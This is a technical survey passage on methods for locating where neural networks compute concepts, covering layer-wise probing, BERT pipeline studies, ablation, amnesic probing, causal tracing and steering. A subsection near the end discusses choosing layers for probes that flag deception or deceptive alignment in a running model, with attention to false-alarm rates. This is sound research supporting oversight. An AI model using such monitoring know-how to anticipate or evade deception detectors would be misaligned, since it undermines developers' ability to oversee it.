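The highest-accuracy rule suits someone who wants to use the probe, since it picks the layer where the probe makes the fewest mistakes. It is a poor guide to where the concept first appears, because most of the rise in accuracy happens by layer 6. It is also fragile, because accuracy at layers 8 and 9 differs by only two examples on a test set of 1,000.

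The tolerance in the second rule is arbitrary. A tolerance of one point moves the location to layer 7, and a tolerance of seven points moves it to layer 5. In real networks the shift can be larger, as it was for the start of the tunnel in ResNet-34.

The steepest rise is hardly more certain here, because accuracy rises by 17 points at layer 5 and 16 at layer 4. With 1,000 test examples and independent errors, the standard error of that one-point difference is about 3.4 points. Relative to the previous layer, accuracy grows by 29% at layer 4 and 24% at layer 5, so a rule based on relative growth picks layer 4 instead, as does the jumping point that Jin and colleagues use.

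### Results that later layers carry forward

In a residual network, a plateau is what we should expect after a concept has formed. If layer 5 writes the concept into the residual stream, the activations at layer 9 are

$$h_9 = h_5 + \Delta_6 + \Delta_7 + \Delta_8 + \Delta_9$$

where $\Delta_l$ is what layer $l$ adds. If none of these additions changes the weighted sum that the probe reads, the probe works equally well at all five layers. Small accidents then decide which of them has the highest accuracy.

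Later layers can also raise accuracy without computing anything new about the concept. Suppose the probe's score at layer 5 is $c + n$, where the concept $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $n$ is normally distributed interference from other information in the stream. If the interference has a standard deviation of 0.85, the probe is right 88% of the time. If later layers cancel some of the interference and its standard deviation drops to 0.63 by layer 8, accuracy rises to about 94.5%. The peak moves to layer 8, even though the concept contributes the same amount to the score as it did at layer 5.

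Probe accuracy can be nearly flat across several layers. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined published probe results for BERT and pointed out that accuracy for the tense of a sentence differed by at most 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11. A claim that BERT represents tense at its best-scoring layer would rest on a very small difference.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that researchers should look for the layer where information emerges and ignore how long the network passes it on. They adapt conditional probing by using the previous layer as the baseline:

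$$\text{gain}_l = \text{Acc}([z^l; z^{l-1}]) - \text{Acc}(z^{l-1})$$

The square brackets mean that the probe receives both layers' activations. A layer that only carries a concept forward has a gain of about zero. Kunz and Kuhlmann tested 12-layer BERT models for seven languages, using small nonlinear probes. In one pair of tasks, the probes predicted the part of speech of words with either their most frequent tag or a rarer one. In the other pair, they predicted either a word's parent or its grandparent in the sentence's grammatical tree.

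| Task | Layer with highest accuracy (average) | Layer with largest gain (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Rarer tag | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 |

In BERT, the layer with the highest accuracy comes much later for rarer tags than for frequent ones, as Kunz and Kuhlmann expected, but the layer with the largest gain comes earlier. The first three layers accounted for about 76% of the total gain on both kinds of tag. Results also varied by language, with accuracy for rarer tags peaking at layer 4 in the Finnish model and at layer 11 in the German one.

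Gains in accuracy from one layer to the next have their own bias towards early layers. Easy examples may be solved almost immediately and account for most of the total gain, which leaves little for the later layers where hard examples are solved. A gain at one token may also come from attention copying a result from another token. Because each gain is measured only against the previous layer, information that a token loses at layer 5 and recovers at layer 8 counts as new at layer 8.

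### Rises in the raw score

Some studies look for the steepest rise in the probe's raw score instead of in its accuracy. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* defines this score as $S_l = \theta^\top x_l$, the weighted sum before any threshold, where $\theta$ is the concept's direction and $x_l$ is the residual stream. Its "belief point" is the layer where the mean score of the positive examples rises most in a single step, and the paper bases its ablations on that layer.

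A raw score grows whenever the activations grow. Suppose that at layer 10 positive examples have a mean score of $+2$ and negative examples $-2$, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that layer 11 doubles every activation. The positive mean rises to $+4$, but the standard deviation doubles too, so a threshold at zero still classifies 97.7% of examples correctly. The positive mean could also rise because every score rises by the same amount, which leaves the two classes no further apart.

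Raw scores can't be compared directly across models either. At the belief point for toxicity, the average score was 102.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.43 in Llama-3.2-1B, and the paper attributes differences of this size to scale. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, also had to account for scale when they pushed activations along a concept's direction. They used a strength of 15 for Llama and Qwen models and 3,000 for Gemma models, because Gemma's activations are much larger.

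These figures compare different models, so they do not measure how much activations grow between layers of the same model. An easy way to avoid mistaking that growth for a concept becoming easier to detect is to divide the difference between the class means by the spread within the classes, or to plot accuracy beside the score. If the score jumps at a layer where accuracy stays level, growing activations are a likely cause.

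### Average depth in BERT

The best-known use of average depth is in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). Older language software often labelled parts of speech first, then parsed the grammar, then worked out meaning. Tenney and colleagues tested whether BERT's layers follow a similar order by fitting probes for eight tasks to the frozen network, mainly to its 24-layer version.

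They did not probe one layer at a time, because information about a phrase may be spread over several layers and the network may discard some of it higher up. Instead, each probe reads a weighted mixture of layers. For token $i$, the mixture is

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{l=0}^{L} s^{(l)} h_i^{(l)}$$

The weights $s^{(l)}$ are positive and add up to one, $\gamma$ sets the overall scale, and training fits both together with the probe. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

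$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{l=0}^{L} l\, s^{(l)}$$

It indicates which layers the probe finds most useful when it can read all of them. To find out how many layers a correct prediction needs, Tenney and colleagues also trained a series of cumulative probes. Probe $P^{(l)}$ can read layers 0 to $l$, and its gain over the probe before it is

$$\Delta^{(l)} = \text{Score}(P^{(l)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(l-1)})$$

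The expected layer is the average depth of these gains:

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta^{(l)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta^{(l)}}$$

The sums start at layer 1, so they leave out whatever the probe can predict from the initial word vectors. Cumulative probes also account for carry-forward, since a layer that only repeats an earlier result gives the probe no new information.

On both measures, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrase types, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). But the two measures gave different absolute depths. For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can guess many easy cases from superficial patterns, while hard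 cases need many more layers.

Individual sentences did not always follow the average order. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes of BERT's 12-layer version first labeled Toronto as a city and later as a sports team. Tenney and colleagues' conference poster shows this change at layers 3 to 7, but shows the probes identifying Toronto as the one being "smoked" at layers 2 to 3. The probes therefore detected Toronto's semantic role before its correct entity type, although entity types come first in the average order.

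An average can also land on a layer where nothing happens. If half the gains come at layer 1 and half at layer 23, the expected layer is 12. Equal mixing weights on all 25 sets of activations give a centre of gravity of 12 as well. Tenney and colleagues found nearly uniform weights for semantic relations. They therefore report how far each distribution is from uniform, which readers need to tell a concept located in the middle from one with no particular location.

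### Does BERT follow the pipeline?

Niu and colleagues tested the claimed order statistically. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlated strongly with a task's place in the pipeline ($r = 0.933$), but the centre of gravity did not ($r = 0.319$, $p = 0.44$). Tasks later in the pipeline also had their gains spread more evenly over the layers, and this unevenness correlated with place in the pipeline almost as strongly as the expected layer did ($r = -0.869$).

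The data therefore fit two explanations. BERT may process meaning later than grammar, or it may process both throughout the network, with meaning spread more evenly across the layers. When gains are concentrated in the early layers, spreading them more evenly raises their average depth, even if no late stage is devoted to meaning. The gains for all eight tasks peaked within the first four layers, and for six of them in the first layer, which favours the second explanation.

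Niu and colleagues also call weighting gains by layer number a statistical fallacy, because layer numbers only give an order. This seems a less serious problem than the spread of the gains. The number of layers an input has passed through is a real count, so its average has a clear meaning even if some layers do more processing than others.

The GridLoc probe, designed to give a finer picture, learns separate weights for layers and token positions, which can vary from sentence to sentence. It was trained on ten tasks with 20 random seeds each. The layers it weighted most heavily for superficial properties, such as sentence length, differed from those for the other properties, but there was hardly any separation between grammar and meaning. The rank correlation with the expected order was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the superficial ones.

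GridLoc's preferred layer also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of more than one layer in six of the ten tasks. On one task, detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, it was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. The preferred words were much more stable. The probe for tense, for example, attended to the verb at almost every layer. It may therefore be easier to establish which words in a sentence hold the information than which layers of the network do.

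Niu and colleagues' results weaken the claim that layers form a pipeline, but they don't refute every difference in depth. Attention weights are an indirect measure of where information is, and eight or ten tasks are few for a correlation. The strong result for the expected layer still needs an explanation, whether that is a true order or a difference in spread.

### Choosing a layer automatically

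A researcher with many concepts and several networks may not want to inspect every profile. In *Concept Probing* (2025), de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite propose a method that automatically selects a layer for each concept, based on how informative the layer's activations are about the concept and how regular they are with respect to it. They report that tests on several networks and datasets support the method.

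Using more than one criterion makes sense. If "informative" meant Shannon information, the input would always be at least as good as any layer, by the data processing inequality, so favouring deeper layers requires some condition on the form of the information. Like the highest-accuracy rule, this kind of automatic choice is meant to find a good layer to probe. It does not identify the layer that computes the concept.

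### Moving a probe between layers

Each layer in a profile has its own probe, so two layers can have the same accuracy for different reasons. A cross-layer transfer test fits a probe at one layer and applies it to another without refitting. If the probe still works, the concept, or something that accompanies it, can be read from the same direction at both layers.

Shou and Guan used such tests to study jealousy in eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They had Gemini 3 Pro write 200 pairs of short scenarios for jealousy, for each of two factors that contribute to it, and for an irrelevant control, the day of the week. One factor was whether another person does better than the narrator. In one pair for this factor, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next singer either sounds professional or also does badly.

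At each layer, Shou and Guan took the average difference between the activations for the positive and negative versions as the concept's direction. They measured accuracy as how often the positive version in a new pair scored higher along this direction than the negative one. Accuracy fluctuated in the early layers, rose in the middle ones and settled near 100% in the middle-to-late layers. For some concepts it also peaked very early. The directions from these early layers did poorly on later layers, and Shou and Guan suspect that they reflected superficial cues such as sentence length.

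When early-layer probes fail on later layers, we can conclude that the directions they found did not stay useful, but we can't tell what those directions represented. The network could have detected the concept early and re-encoded it later, which would also make the early probes fail. A probe that relied on a superficial cue could transfer well if that cue persisted through the residual stream. Matching the two versions of each scenario for length would directly test whether the probes relied on length.

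The prompts also partly explain the high accuracy in later layers. Each prompt had the model judge the factor as "High" or "Low" and ended just before the answer, where the probe read the activations. Shou and Guan kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly. The last layers had to contain the right answer for the model to give it, so accuracy near 100% there is unsurprising.

A probe can still transfer to a later layer when the concept's direction has changed. Suppose that layer 5 adds the concept $c$ along one direction, and layer 8 adds $3c$ along a second direction at right angles to it. The difference between the class means now points mostly along the second direction, and its cosine with the original direction is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. (Identical directions have a cosine of 1, and directions at right angles have a cosine of 0.) The original contribution remains, so the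 probe from layer 5 works as well as before unless later layers have added interference along its direction. Interference unrelated to the concept would make the old probe less accurate without changing the difference between the class means or the cosine, so detecting this loss requires a transfer test rather than a comparison of directions.

### Concepts that form over several regions

All four rules give one location per concept, but Henry (2026) argues in *The Concept Allocation Zone* that a concept typically forms over several regions of depth. Henry, an independent researcher, is the sole author of this preprint and a companion paper. He posted both in May 2026 and corrected versions in August, which withdrew several earlier claims.

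Henry measures how far apart two classes $A$ and $B$, such as credible and non-credible text, are at each layer:

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar{h}_A^{(l)} - \bar{h}_B^{(l)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{tr}\,\Sigma_A^{(l)} + \text{tr}\,\Sigma_B^{(l)}\right)}}$$

$S(l)$ is the distance between the class means divided by the typical spread within a class. The division is necessary because the raw distance also grows when all the activations grow. The low points of the $S(l)$ curve divide the network into regions, each around a local peak. Across 35 models and seven concepts, each concept had an average of 2.2 regions per model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the order of events in time peaked at 17% and 50% of the network's depth.

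The number of regions depends on how small a bump counts as a peak. In GPT-2-XL, lowering the minimum peak size from 10% of the highest separation to 0.5% raised the total number of regions for the seven concepts from 7 to 10. Regions are defined so that every layer belongs to one, so saying that a concept forms "in a region" means little without the region's width and height.

As Henry acknowledges, $S(l)$ does not always rise and fall with linear detectability. The measure of class separation used by He and Su has the same weakness. In the earlier example with the activations $c + u$ and $u$, subtracting the second from the first raises $S$ from 0.71 to 1, although a linear probe could already recover $c$ perfectly.

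Henry published seven predictions before running the full analysis. The corrected preprint rates none of them as supported on its own data, although a companion validation study with more concepts rates some as partially supported. One failed prediction was that removing a concept's direction in the middle of a region would give the best ratio of suppression to damage elsewhere. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the direction persisted in the residual stream after the region, so removing it at any later layer suppressed the concept about equally well. Damage to other abilities was lowest near the end of the network, which made late layers the best place to intervene. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma models, but these are also newer and differ in design, so the cause is unclear.

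Another correction shows how much a result can depend on the location rule. The original version reported that concepts appeared in a similar order across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.473. In the new analysis of 29 models, the median was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from no agreement. That analysis places each concept at the region with the highest composite score, which combines a region's height, width and geometric coherence. For the same models and concepts, using the region with the tallest peak instead gives a median of 0.43.

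The companion preprint, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), compares a concept's direction at the start and end of each region. Across 29 models and 17 concepts, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.285. Sampling error alone would give a cosine near 0.97, so the directions did change. But the cosine in the example above was only slightly higher, at 0.32, even though the earlier contribution was unchanged. A low cosine is therefore not evidence that the network replaced one encoding with another.

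Henry also tested whether it is better to take a probe's direction just after a region, where the direction has stopped turning, than at the peak inside the region. Judged by the effect of removing the direction, the later layer did better in 341 of 493 comparisons. The corrected version adds a control at matched depth. The layer just after the region did better than this control in only 263 comparisons (53%), which is no better than chance, so any later layer would apparently have done about as well.

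### Choosing a layer for a monitor

A developer who wants a probe to flag deception in a running model needs a layer where the probe does so reliably. The layer can serve this purpose whether it computed the concept or received it from an earlier layer. Henry lists three common choices of layer: the final layer, the layer with the highest separation, and a fixed middle-to-late depth chosen by convention or by a search over layers.

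The final layer is a doubtful default because many concepts in language models become harder to detect near the output. A fixed depth may suit only some concepts. Henry cites average depths from the companion validation study that range from 21% of the way through the network for specificity to 81% for exfiltration (taking data out of a system without permission).

Shou and Guan suggest monitoring the middle-to-late layers for signs of deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Their evidence comes from scenarios about jealousy. For Gemma-3-12B, they selected layer 23, about halfway through the network, because changing the activations there reliably shifted the model's answers. A good layer for changing behaviour may not be the best one for detecting it, and a jealousy probe is weak evidence about where a deception probe would work.

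Searching over layers is more defensible, provided that the score matches the intended use. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive and a probe wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, it will raise about 50 false alarms for every deceptive response. The developer should therefore choose the layer whose probe catches the most deception at a fixed, very low rate of false alarms, which may not be the layer with the highest overall accuracy.

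The examples used for the search should also include kinds of deception that are absent from the probe's training data. Otherwise the search may favour a layer that encodes the wording of the training examples particularly well. Honest text that discusses or quotes lies is a useful test, because a probe that detects the topic of deception will flag it too.

Picking the best of many layers also inflates its measured accuracy. Suppose 80 layers all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the developer tests each on the same 500 examples. If their errors were independent, the best layer would score about 93% by chance. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller. An unbiased estimate still requires a third set of examples, not used to fit the probes or choose the layer. A monitor can also avoid the choice by reading several layers at once, as Tenney and colleagues'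 probes do, but it then has more weights and needs more examples of deception to fit them.

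## Interventions that test where a concept is computed and used

Researchers use interventions to test a location suggested by a layer profile. They change the activations there and measure the effect on later computation. If a chess network uses the concept "the queen can be captured" at layer 6, erasing that information there should change the network's moves. If the moves stay the same, that is evidence against the suggested location.

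### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching starts with two runs on inputs that differ in the concept, such as two nearly identical chess positions where the queen can be captured in only one. The researcher copies some activations from the first run into the second and lets the later layers run as usual. If the output moves towards that of the first run, the copied activations contain a difference that affects the output. Copying a whole layer is uninformative because the later layers depend only on that layer, so they always reproduce the first output. Researchers therefore copy something smaller, such as one token's activations or the contribution of one attention step. This also copies any unrelated differences in those activations, so the inputs should differ in as little as possible besides the concept.

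Ablation removes something from the activations. To remove the direction $w$ that a probe has found, a researcher computes

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

after which the probe gives every input the same score. If the network needs this direction, its output should get worse, and by more than when the researcher removes a random direction.

Steering instead adds the direction, $h' = h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The output should then shift towards what the network produces when the concept is present. If it does, later layers respond to the direction, but they may not rely on it for ordinary inputs.

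In a residual network, results also depend on whether the researcher changes the residual stream itself or only what one layer adds to it. Suppose that layer 5 of a 12-layer network computes a concept and adds it to the stream, layer 9 uses it to compute the output, and no other layer uses or changes it.

| | Layers 1–4 | Layer 5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe detects the concept after this layer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
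| Removing the concept from the stream after this layer changes the output | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deleting this layer's own addition makes the concept undetectable at layer 12 | No | Yes | No | No |

The probe gives the same result at every layer from 5 onward. Removing the concept from the stream shows the range of layers between where it is written and where it is read. Only deleting individual additions to the stream identifies layer 5 as the layer that writes it. Real networks seldom have such sharp boundaries, and in the older models that Henry tested, removing the concept still had an effect at every later layer.

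### Toxicity that does not affect the next token

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies ablation to the question of whether the computation behind a probe's score also produces the model's output. The researchers first replace each feed-forward step with a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active on any prompt:

$$\text{feed-forward}_l(x) \approx \sum_i f_{l,i}\, d_{l,i} + b_l$$

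Here $f_{l,i}$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active and $d_{l,i}$ is the direction it adds to the stream. An attribution graph starts from a chosen number, usually the model's score for the next token, and traces estimated influence back from feature to feature. For each prompt, the researchers built a second graph that starts from the probe's score. They then sorted the features by whether they appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both.

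They removed each group in turn on 50 prompts per concept, at the layer where the mean raw score rises most steeply. The table shows the probe's score in Gemma-2-2B after each removal and, in brackets, the share of prompts whose most likely next token changed.

| Concept and layer | Nothing removed | Probe-only features | Token-only features | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 22 | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
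| Sentiment, 21 | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning, 15 | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness, 14 | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the probe's score by 60% without ever changing the next token, while removing the token-only features changed the token every time and barely affected the score. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features cut the score by 29% and changed the token on a quarter of the prompts. Removing the shared features cut the truthfulness score by 93%. The paper suggests that checking a fact relies partly on the same mechanisms as generating text. The reasoning scores are negative because the probe's direction pointed away from all the test prompts, so a move towards zero is a loss.

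Llama-3.2-1B showed the same separation for toxicity. The score fell from 0.43 to −0.10, but the token did not change. The model's truthfulness result is uninformative because the probe was only 55.2% accurate at the chosen layer and had about 11 features of its own.

The researchers' method of choosing features makes some separation likely. Each graph keeps only the features that together account for 80% of the estimated effect on its target, so a probe-only feature already looked unimportant for the token. The test could still have failed, because the estimates hold the network's nonlinear steps fixed, and it partly did for truthfulness. The token-only groups were also larger than the probe-only groups. For toxicity, they had about 347 features and 190 features respectively. Removing the same number of random features would help show how much of the 100% is due to group size.

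Even taken at face value, the result concerns a single token. The top token can stay the same while its probability changes, and a model's representation of an insult might affect its output several sentences later, for example whether it refuses a request. The experiment supports the claim that a network can build a concept, and a probe can detect it, without the concept driving the output that the researcher measured. The networks of Ravichander and colleagues, which encoded tense even though their task never required it, also support this claim.

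The graphs also show why it would be misleading to say that Gemma computes toxicity at layer 22. Much of the computation happened well before the score's steepest rise. Two of the features that best predicted the probe's output are in the first layer, one for insults about a person's intelligence and one for expletives and slurs. In the example prompts the researchers examined, graphs for neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features from somewhere between layers 8 and 12 onwards.

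### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, compared how well probes detect a property with how much a network suffers from losing it. They used the 12-layer version of BERT and six linguistic properties:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that this classifier can no longer read anything from them.
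3. Fit a new classifier to what is left and project again, until a classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations through the rest of the network and count how often it still predicts the right word.

The repetition is necessary because many directions can carry the same property. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed an equal number of random directions. The table shows results for the last layer, where the unaltered network predicted 94% of words correctly.

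| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words correct, random removal | Words correct, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
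| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Coarse parts of speech clearly matter, since removing them lowered performance by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by fewer than five. Phrase boundaries do not seem to matter at this layer, even though probes detected them about 25 points above the majority baseline. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was about 0.09 ($p = 0.87$).

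Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the procedure removed very different numbers of directions for each. This version of BERT has 768 activations per token, so removing 738 directions, as the procedure did for dependencies, leaves only 30. Removing that many random directions also destroyed most of the network's accuracy, so the 87-point loss for dependencies is weak evidence that the network uses them. Elazar and colleagues advise against ranking properties by how much accuracy falls when they are removed.

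The network's input also included the word it was supposed to predict, so much of the task was copying. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy before any removal was 57.0%. Removing coarse parts of speech then lowered accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 2.4 for removing random directions. Function words were affected most. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" dropped from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns dropped from 43% to 34%, and in one sentence BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and". Removing dependency information and removing random directions both left accuracy at exactly 4.67%, so by the study's own criterion there is no evidence that BERT uses dependency information.

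Repeating the removal at each layer showed that the layers where a property was easiest to detect were often not the ones where removing it did the most harm. With the word hidden, probes could read coarse parts of speech accurately only towards the end of the network, yet removing them did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. With the word visible, probes scored above 80% at every layer, but the harm peaked at layer 11. These results are hard to reconcile with the pipeline of Tenney and colleagues, in which parts of speech come first, although their main results are for a larger BERT.

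### Detectability and playing strength in chess

In chess, researchers can measure a concept's importance directly, because a program that lacks the concept should lose more games. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) trained Stockfish 15.1's position-evaluation network on all the training data. They also trained six restricted versions, each without any of the positions in which a particular concept applied. Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against the regular one.

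The version trained without any positions where only one side has a queen lost 31.6 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. The losses were 21.7 points for the bishop pair, 11.7 for the rook pair, 10.0 for the knight pair and 6.7 for bishops on opposite colours. For a deliberately pointless concept, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, the loss was 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

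Probes on the network's second layer detected a bishop-pair advantage and a knight-pair advantage almost equally well, although the bishop pair is worth twice as much in Elo. Both concepts come from counting pieces, which may be why they are similarly easy to detect. Across all six concepts, linear probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with importance. With so few concepts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so 0.69 is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. The drop in accuracy from the regular network to the one trained without the concept correlated more strongly with importance, at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for probes that were small neural networks.

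Withholding data has an advantage over ablation because it doesn't feed a trained network activations it has never produced, but it can't show which layers use the concept. The network trained without knight-pair advantages also overvalued the second knight, so some of its losses may come from this error rather than from missing knowledge. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that leaving out positions may also remove other useful concepts that tend to occur in them.

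### Tracing facts and editing them

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and gives the answer "Seattle" a probability $P$.
2. In the corrupted run, random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this probability to $P_*$.
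3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher copies in the clean activations for one token at one layer, which gives the probability $P_{*,\text{restored}}$.

The indirect effect of the copied activations is

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\text{restored}} - P_*$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the contributions of feed-forward steps at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When they kept the feed-forward steps at that token in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring higher layers helped almost as much as before. The early vectors therefore act through the feed-forward steps in the middle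 layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that those steps retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later moves the facts to the end of the sentence.

One test of the proposal changes the model's weights. The method treats the output matrix $W$ of one feed-forward step as a memory that returns a value for each key. It computes a key $k_*$ for the subject and a value $v_*$ that makes the model give a new answer, then changes the matrix so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ while disturbing other entries as little as possible. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This result does not by itself show that the edit worked because it was in the right place.

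Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and editing each one at several layers. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that people usually edit, but edits to those layers still worked. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, the editing method's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

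These two percentages exaggerate the case, because there was little for tracing to predict. Average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation is probably between the last layer and the others. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving plenty for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the model was trained to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that closely copies the tracing set-up.

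One simple explanation is that layers add their outputs to the residual stream. Suppose layer 18 adds two units of evidence that a university is in Spain. An edit at layer 6 that adds five units for Sweden can outweigh this, even if layer 6 played no part in recalling the fact before the edit. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar, that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could. The finding therefore weakens successful edits as evidence of where a fact is stored more than it weakens causal tracing, which measures where information about the fact is during a run.

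Neither method pinpoints a single layer. Hase and colleagues restored five neighbouring layers at a time, so an effect traced to "layer 6" comes from restoring layers 4 to 8. According to Sharkey and colleagues, research that edits or intervenes on individual layers suggests that a whole layer is too coarse a unit for dividing up a network.

### The best layer for steering and the best for detection

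Probing and steering can work best at different layers, even for the same concept. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied an image transformer trained to tell individual gorillas apart, without labels for sex or age. Linear probes could still detect both in gorillas the network had not seen in training, with a peak AUC of 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age. Both became easier to detect towards the later layers.

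To test whether the network uses sex to recognise individuals, they steered each photograph's activations towards the opposite sex and looked up the five most similar photographs of other gorillas. They counted how often the majority of those five changed from the same sex to the opposite sex. Steering did little in the early layers and began to work in the middle ones. Layer 9 gave the best balance between a strong effect and little damage. At a strength of 16, the majority switched in 24% of cases, compared with under 4% for random directions.

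Steering needs a layer where the direction is already accurate and enough processing remains for a change to produce a different match. Detection needs only an accurate direction, which may be why it keeps improving in later layers. The gap is modest, since layer 9 is already fairly late in the network and probes work well there too.

Age was nearly as detectable as sex, but steering changed the matches only at strengths that also pushed the results outside the normal range. Nolting and colleagues found that gorillas of the same age group form tighter clusters, so moving a photograph out of its cluster tends to ruin the representation before it reaches the other group. A failed attempt to steer is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use a concept.

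### How interventions can mislead

An intervention can force a network into states that no real input produces. Suppose an activation $z$ lies between −1 and 1 for every real input, and a later unit computes $\text{ReLU}(z - 3)$. The unit outputs zero on every real input, so the network doesn't use $z$ through it. Steering that adds 5 to $z$ turns the unit on and can change the network's output, so $z$ can look important even if the network never uses it on real inputs.

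Nolting and colleagues guard against this by measuring how far each steered result lies from its nearest normal neighbour and discounting it if the distance exceeds the 99th percentile for unaltered photographs. Fewer than 1% of results failed this check at steering strength 16, but nearly all did at strength 64. The check covers only the network's final output, so intermediate activations could still be abnormal. Causal tracing carries a similar risk because it adds noise three times as large as the normal variation in word vectors, although Meng and colleagues report that their results hold for other kinds of noise. Patching in activations from a second real input is safer, but the network may never encounter such a mixture of two runs in normal use.

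Redundant copies cause the opposite error. Let a concept $c$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let two activations both equal $c$, and let the output be the sign of their sum. Removing either activation leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Elazar and colleagues' repeated projections remove linear copies at the same layer and token, but a nonlinear copy may remain, or attention may bring back a copy from another token.

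Their own results show how much removed information a network can recover. When the word was visible, removing coarse part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of later probes by only 6 to 13 points, presumably because later layers could work out the part of speech again from the word. Removing it in the second half of the network lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. When the word was hidden, removal at layer 2 left later probes with 33% to 42% accuracy, not far above the 32% from always guessing the most common label. A small effect from an early ablation may therefore mean that later layers recomputed the removed information.

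Entangled concepts are harder to isolate, because removing one direction also removes part of any other direction that is not at right angles to it. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct labels after the removal and retrained its output layer. If the removal had taken out only the property, this should repair the damage. The labels raised even an undamaged network's accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so full repair means about 97% to 98%. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% after coarse parts of speech were removed, but only to 73.8% after dependencies were removed, so removing dependencies had also destroyed much other information.

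Steering along a probe's direction can also change more than the named concept. When Nolting and colleagues mapped which parts of a photograph influenced the sex probe, the maps for nursing females often highlighted the infant. Steering towards "female" may therefore partly mean steering towards "with an infant", which could explain some of the 24% of matches that switched. Repeating the experiment without photographs of infants would show how many.
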